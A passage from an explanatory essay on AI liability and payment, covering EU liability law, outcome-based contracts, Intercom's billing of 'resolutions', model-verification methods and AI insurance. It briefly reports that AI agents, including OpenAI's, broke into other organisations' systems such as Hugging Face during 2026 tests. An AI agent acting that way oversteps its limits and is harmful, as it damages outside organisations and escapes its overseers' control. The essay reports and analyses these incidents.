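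Germany's chamber of commerce association, DIHK, argued that the evidence rules in the German government's draft went further than the directive required and would create disproportionate bureaucracy. Documenting every model and setting could well cost a small software company more than the few claims it is likely to face. A large provider can spread that cost over millions of users, and already needs much of the same information to find and fix errors.

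Providers can also reduce their exposure without becoming more open. They might refuse dosage questions, settle strong claims early or require app sellers to cover their losses. Refusing dosage questions prevents some injuries but also denies useful answers to people who would have checked them. Insurance spreads the cost of injuries, and it could encourage better records if insurers charged more to companies that couldn't show how often their models failed.

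### The liability law that the EU withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the cases that product liability doesn't reach. It aimed to help people who had to prove that someone was at fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm.

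In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). In May the European Parliament's consumer committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15 in a draft opinion that called such a law premature (Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Two months later, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

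The dispute returned after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that these incidents led several members of the European Parliament to point to gaps in the law. In a debate on 22 October, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak argued that if a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable, and that AI companies should face the same standard.

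The comparison is less damaging to the current rules than it sounds, because the new directive already applies that standard when defective software injures someone. Van Sparrentak has a stronger point in wanting a law that also covers the testing and development of AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Under the product liability directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it had not yet placed the product on the market or put it into service. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into, couldn't have claimed under the directive in any case, because it is a company.

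Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, argues that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Victims still have to prove fault and causation under national law, which is especially hard when an AI system acts autonomously.

On the other side, the Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the withdrawn proposal but that national governments were very reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the product liability directive already cover some aspects of liability.

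That is true for physical injury, but the AI Act's fines do little for a business that an agent has harmed. Companies also face 27 sets of national rules on fault, which *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, calls "legal roulette". A common EU law could help competitiveness by reducing the cost of dealing with those differences, although strict evidence rules would add to companies' costs.

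Some support for new rules has come from the AI industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. Such a law would probably affect only a few large developers and not cover ordinary errors.

Reviving the old proposal would help some people who lose money, but not most of the customers described here. It covered claims outside contracts and let each country decide which losses deserved compensation. A business harmed by someone else's agent might have benefited in a country that compensates financial loss, if it could show that the agent's provider or user was at fault. A customer disputing a token count would still have had to sue under the contract, with no new right to see the provider's records.

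## Which ways of paying and checking would change the incentive?

Liability law does little for customers who have lost only money, but they can protect themselves by changing how they pay or asking for better evidence. If a provider earns nothing from failed work, it has less reason to use a cheap model or cut the model's reasoning short. Paying by result works best when customers can easily judge the output, and becomes expensive when they can't. Secure hardware or an outside tester can confirm which model ran, and insurance can cover some of the losses from the errors that remain.

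### What it costs to pay by result

Suppose a provider can do a task with a model that costs it 1 and succeeds 60% of the time, or with one that costs 3 and succeeds 90% of the time. If the customer pays a flat fee and can't tell which model the provider used, the provider earns 2 more per task by using the cheaper one.

Paying only for successes can change the incentive. The better model succeeds on 30 more tasks out of 100, so the provider recovers its extra cost of 2 per task if each success earns it at least 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.7. At that minimum, the average payment is 6 per task, because one task in ten still fails.

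The customer has to pay more if its checker makes mistakes. A checker that gives the right verdict 80% of the time would pass 74% of the better model's work and 56% of the cheap model's. The gap between their pass rates shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18, so the bonus has to rise to about 11.1 and the average payment to about 8.2.

The table also includes the case in which the customer can see which model ran and pays for the better one. The last row assumes that the customer could otherwise buy the cheap model's work for 1.

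| | Customer can see the model | Perfect checker | Checker right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus per passed task | None needed | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Average payment for the better model | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Value of a success that justifies paying for it | 6.7 | 16.7 | 24.1 |

If a success is worth 10 to the customer, the better model adds 3 in value and 2 in cost. But a customer who can't see which model ran is better off accepting the cheaper one, because the bonus would cost more than the improvement is worth.

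Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, worked out the general form of these contracts. Their customer knows how often each model passes the check but has only an upper limit on how much more the better model costs to run. They proved that the cheapest contract has the same form as the best statistical test for telling the models apart, with the customer paying when the test points to the better model. When the check gives only a pass or a fail, the result is:

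*average payment = extra cost of the better model ÷ (1 − cheap model's pass rate ÷ better model's pass rate)*

In the example, that is 2 ÷ (1 − 0.6 ÷ 0.9), or 6.

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and its programming version. Uncertainty about the provider's costs raised the average payment by about 15%. The easier of two sets of programming problems needed the more expensive contract, because the smaller models performed closer to the largest one there. For conversations that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10, the contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a standard fee for most, and extra for the best. The models are old, and a real customer would often not know which cheaper models a provider might use or how well they perform.

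The bonus in the example is expensive partly because the provider never has to pay the customer, a standard assumption in this research. If the provider paid a penalty of 3 for each failure, the customer could offer 3.67 per success. The gap between success and failure would still be 6.67, but the average net payment would fall from 6 to 3, which is what the better model costs. Providers' standard terms rule out such penalties, and a provider would have good reason to refuse one if the customer alone decided what counted as a failure.

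### When checking also costs money

Checking can cost more than the task, as in the earlier example of a 50-cent task that cost $2 to check. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which the customer starts with a cheap check and pays for a thorough one only after certain results. The contract states in advance which results lead to the thorough check and what the provider earns in each case.

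The cost of inspection can cancel out the customer's gain. In one of their examples, a better model costs 1 more and produces work worth 2, but only an inspection that costs 1 can show that the provider used it. The customer pays 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, so the net gain is zero.

The researchers proved that a computer can quickly find the best contract for getting the top model when the two checks are independent. In that case, the customer never has to reward more than one combination of results, such as passing both sets of tests. Finding a good contract is also manageable when the provider has only a few models to choose from. With many models and related checks, even finding a contract within a fixed fraction of the best one is NP-hard.

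The researchers tried the idea on answers to 805 prompts from three OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the thorough check was a person comparing it with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the customer inspected only short answers, paid $0.47 for those the person preferred, and paid $0.03 for long answers without reading them. If a preferred answer is worth $2 to the customer, the average gain was $1.00, 14% more than under the best contract without this choice.

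In a second experiment, six OpenAI models repaired software, and the customer could run a few tests before deciding whether to run more. When tests were cheap, it was best to run more on work that had passed all the first ones. As tests became more expensive, it was better to run more on work that had failed them all, and eventually to stop after the first round. For these models, the best combination was three tests in the first round and 17 in the second.

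Customers could also check a random sample of tasks. In the first example, if a customer checked half the tasks and paid 13.3 for each success found, the provider would earn the same on average as if the customer checked them all and paid 6.7. Checking one task in a hundred would require a bonus of 667. In theory, the customer could check so rarely that checking cost almost nothing, but few providers would accept a tiny chance of an enormous payment. The researchers suggest a more practical rule under which an inspection can reduce the provider's payment but never increase it.

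### Hidden effort and early exits

A provider that uses the right model can also save money by cutting its reasoning short. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a provider that secretly chooses the model and the number of tokens, and receives a share of the value of its output. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens, but each token helps less than the one before.

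They showed that as its share rises, the provider uses more tokens and switches to the better model at a certain threshold. Token use rises slowly, though. By their formula, each doubling of the share adds only about 131 tokens for the smallest Llama model they tested on mathematics problems.

For Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the theory predicted that the provider would switch to the larger model at a share of 36.7%. A program that learned by trial and error which choice paid best switched at 40.9%. If the customer could be sure the larger model was running, the best share to offer would be only about 23% by the same formula. The customer has to offer more than that because it can't tell which model is running.

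Some pairs of models had no workable threshold. A small DeepSeek model could eventually solve 75% of the problems, compared with 50% for the smallest Llama, but it needed almost 1,000 tokens to get any right. At the assumed token prices, a provider would choose Llama even if the provider received the full value of the output. The main results also assume that checking is free, so real customers would have to pay more than these shares suggest.

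All these contracts can fail if the customer is free to leave, as most AI customers are. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) starts with a customer who pays per success and leaves after the first one. In the original example, the provider is paid 6.7 for that success whichever model it uses. Reaching it costs an average of 1.67 with the cheap model (1 ÷ 0.6) and 3.33 with the better one (3 ÷ 0.9), so the provider chooses the cheap model and the customer gets more failures.

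On a set of 50 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7 but cost about 3.4 times as much. A provider whose customers leave after one success would earn more with Sonnet.

Paying a large sum only if every task succeeds would not fix the incentive. If the customer stays until the first failure and then leaves, the record always includes a failure, so the provider never gets paid and might as well use the cheap model.

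Velasevic and colleagues' main theorem gives the contract that works with the smallest maximum payment, whatever rule the customer uses for leaving. At the end, the customer pays a fixed sum if the better model was at least as likely as the cheap one to produce the whole record, and otherwise pays nothing. In the example, each success is 1.5 times as likely with the better model (90% against 60%), while each failure is four times as likely with the cheap one (40% against 10%). A provider with one failure would need four successes to be paid, because three successes are only about 3.4 times as likely with the better model, too little to offset the failure.

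An honest provider can still be unlucky and earn nothing. The customer can reduce that risk by accepting weaker records, but then has to promise a larger sum to preserve the incentive. A customer who doesn't know the models' success rates can instead keep a running score of how far the work falls below a promised standard, like the one Artola Velasco and colleagues use to audit token counts. In both cases, the researchers assume the customer has enough bargaining power to set the terms.

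### Who decides that the AI succeeded?

Few customers have the power to negotiate payment by result. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that if a handful of companies come to dominate the AI market, only large customers will be able to do so. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI offers such payment to some major customers for work such as customer support. Smaller businesses can already get it from some software companies, but on the seller's terms. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

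Intercom, which makes customer service software, charges 99 cents when its AI agent Fin resolves a conversation. According to Rike and Buchanan, Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21 at first, so it had a strong reason to make Fin cheaper to run and more reliable. If Fin resolved 600 of 1,000 conversations instead of 500, Intercom would collect an extra $99. By contrast, a better model reduced the provider's revenue in the earlier failed-task example, where the provider charged for every attempt.

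But Intercom also defines what counts as a resolution. If the customer's client doesn't reply within 24 hours of Fin's last answer, Intercom assumes the problem is solved. Under its pricing rules, it charges even when a frustrated person leaves without asking for more help. *Pricing por resultado en IA* (Velasco, 2026) calls this arrangement a referee on the payroll, because the company that certifies the result earns money by certifying it.

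In May 2025, an Intercom customer counted 40 support tickets that had involved Fin over four weeks (bosbeest, 2025, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*). Fin had marked 16 as resolved, but the customer found that nine of those were not. That left seven real resolutions, or 17.5% of the tickets (the post gives 12.5%, apparently by mistake), instead of the reported 40%. At 99 cents for each of the 16, the business would have paid $2.26 per problem solved. This is a small sample from an already dissatisfied customer, so it doesn't show how often Fin's count is wrong in general.

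Intercom had announced that it wouldn't charge if an employee replied after Fin, but it told bosbeest that the announcement was a mistake. It still charges if the person got an answer from Fin and didn't ask for more help, even when an employee then joins the conversation. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a business could otherwise avoid every charge by having an employee add a short reply. Any definition of success has to protect the seller from customers who wrongly deny that the work succeeded, and protect customers from a seller who wrongly claims that it did.

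Some of Intercom's rules favour the customer. The company cancels the charge if the person returns to the same conversation for more help, and it doesn't charge when Fin passes a frustrated person to an employee or gets no reply to a clarifying question. But someone who received a wrong answer may believe it and not come back. Under a 24-hour rule, Jake Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot would probably have counted as a success.

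A seller can also widen the definition of a billable result. Intercom now charges $0.99 for some conversations that Fin hands over to an employee, if the business has set up a procedure that ends in a handover. The same handover is free if it follows from the business's general rules. Intercom also lists a price of $9.99 when Fin judges a sales prospect suitable and $0.99 when it judges one unsuitable. The business sets the criteria, but Intercom earns about ten times as much when Fin decides that a borderline prospect meets them.

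Even businesses that work with the seller can misdescribe the terms. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, writes in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that Intercom charges "only when a customer confirms" that the answer helped, which is stricter than Intercom's own rules.

Zendesk, a competitor, has a tougher test for its automated resolutions, which cost $1.50 to $2 each. A conversation has to stay closed for 72 hours, and an AI evaluation has to confirm that the answer addressed the problem (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*). The evaluation is better than relying on the customer's silence alone, though Zendesk still supplies the evaluator. Under a newer plan without a fee per user, Zendesk charges from 99 cents for an issue resolved "by AI, a human, or both". A business on that plan could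 pay for a problem that its own employee solved, so the price is partly a new way to charge for the software.

Customers could ask for the right to review a random sample. Suppose a business pays for 10,000 resolutions a month at 99 cents, and an independent reviewer reads 100 of them at $2 each. If 30 are unresolved, the contract could reduce the $9,900 bill by 30%, or $2,970, for a review that cost $200. The true share of unresolved cases could be from about 21% to 40%, so the parties might prefer to average several months. This rule would leave the seller with much less to gain from counting doubtful cases as successes.

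### Proof that doesn't rest on the provider's word

If customers could confirm which model ran, they would not need to pay a large bonus to get the better one. Tests based on text alone can't reliably confirm this. Three other methods provide stronger evidence, but they require the cooperation of the provider or the model's developer.

Attestation by secure hardware is the most practical check at present. The processor runs the model in a protected area that the provider's other software can't alter. It calculates a short code from the model and software it has loaded, then signs that code with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer compares the code with the one published for the advertised model. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected area, or the provider could attest one machine and answer from another.

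Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests running at once, output fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it fell by 15%, from 117 to 99. A busy provider's slowdown would usually be closer to 2.9%, which would add about 9 cents to a hardware cost of $3 per million tokens. The slowdown could be different for models that need many processors.

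Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the hardware manufacturer. The provider usually has physical access to the machine, so the hardware must also resist tampering by the provider. For a proprietary model, a matching code shows only that the provider ran the same files as before. If independent testers published the code for the version they tested, customers could confirm that they were getting that version. Attestation could also cover standing instructions, effort settings and the program that counts tokens, but only if the provider includes them in what the hardware measures. Without them, attestation would not have revealed the changes that made Claude Code worse.

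Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a code that commits it to one set of model parameters. For each answer, it produces a mathematical proof that those parameters generated the output, without revealing the parameters. In principle, the proof could also establish how many reasoning tokens the model generated while keeping their text secret, but it could not show that the model needed them.

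The obstacle is the extra computing time, which Cai and colleagues describe as substantial for large models. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, could take almost 15 minutes to prove a single calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems may be faster, but proving every answer would still be impractical for most services. A provider could instead prove a small random sample of answers, as *IMMACULATE* proposes. The customer or an auditor should choose the sample after the answers arrive, so that the provider can't treat those requests differently.

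A third party can also check whether the provider used the promised model by feeding the request and its answer through its own copy of that model and calculating how likely each token was. This usually takes much less computation than generating the answer again. If a provider sent 10% of requests to a different model and each check reliably detected the switch, 44 random checks would have a 99% chance of catching at least one.

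The checks are less reliable in practice. Even in a controlled setting, Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities of early tokens varied with the processor and software. A tester therefore has to tolerate small differences, so a slightly reduced copy of the model may pass. The tester also needs the model's parameters and, for a reasoning model, the hidden reasoning. Testers can get these for open-weight models, but a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give a trusted auditor access.

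| Method | Extra cost | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 3% to 15% less output in one small test | Which model and software ran | Tampering with hardware; settings outside the measured software |
| Cryptographic proof | Very high for large models | That a committed model produced the output | Whether the committed model is the one testers evaluated |
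| Re-execution | One extra run per request checked | Whether the output fits the advertised model | Close copies; requests nobody checks |

These methods work best alongside payment by result, because none of them shows that an answer is correct or that a long chain of reasoning was useful. In the worked example, attestation would let the customer pay 3 instead of 6 for the better model, and a smaller bonus could then encourage the provider to use it well.

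An honest provider has a commercial reason to offer such proof, since some customers would buy the better model only if they could check that it was running. But a provider that currently profits from customers not knowing which model is running would lose that profit by offering proof. The honest provider also gains little from paying for proof if customers don't ask for it.

### What insurers can add

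A customer who gets the right model may still get a wrong answer and want insurance for the loss. Some insurers have moved to exclude such losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for any actual or alleged use of AI, in several kinds of professional and management liability policies. AIG and Great American also sought permission from US regulators in 2025 to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use them.

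Insurers decide whether to add these exclusions to a particular policy, so a business may still be covered. A business that relies on AI has reason to check its policy when it renews, because with a standard provider contract and an AI exclusion, it could find that neither the provider nor the insurer will pay for a serious error.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. A seller can promise customers a certain accuracy, and the insurer covers the cost if the product falls short. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. If a policy were based on a model getting 5% of answers wrong, a rise to 15% could lead to a payment, but the customer would normally bear the losses from the expected 5%.

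Insurers need information that ordinary customers rarely get. Suppose a business uses AI for 100,000 tasks a year and each undetected error costs $20. It would expect to lose $20,000 a year at an error rate of 1% and $60,000 at 3%. An insurer that couldn't tell which businesses had the lower error rate might charge everyone $40,000, which would drive away the safer businesses, as in Akerlof's car market. To set a sensible premium, the insurer needs test results on similar work, records of past errors, and notice when the model or its settings change. Munich Re and Armilla assess a system before they insure it.

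Insurance could give providers a direct financial reason to measure their error rates and share them with someone outside the company. It would work less well if the provider could choose a favourable test or change the model after the assessment, so insurers have reason to want attestation and random checks. Insurance can also weaken a provider's incentive to prevent errors, unless the provider pays part of each loss or a higher premium after claims.

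A business buyer can ask a provider to guarantee an error rate and show that an insurer will back the guarantee. The buyer can learn something from this even if the insurer keeps the test results confidential. If no insurer will back the guarantee at a reasonable price, the risk may be high or too hard to measure, and the buyer should allow for either possibility before relying on the output.
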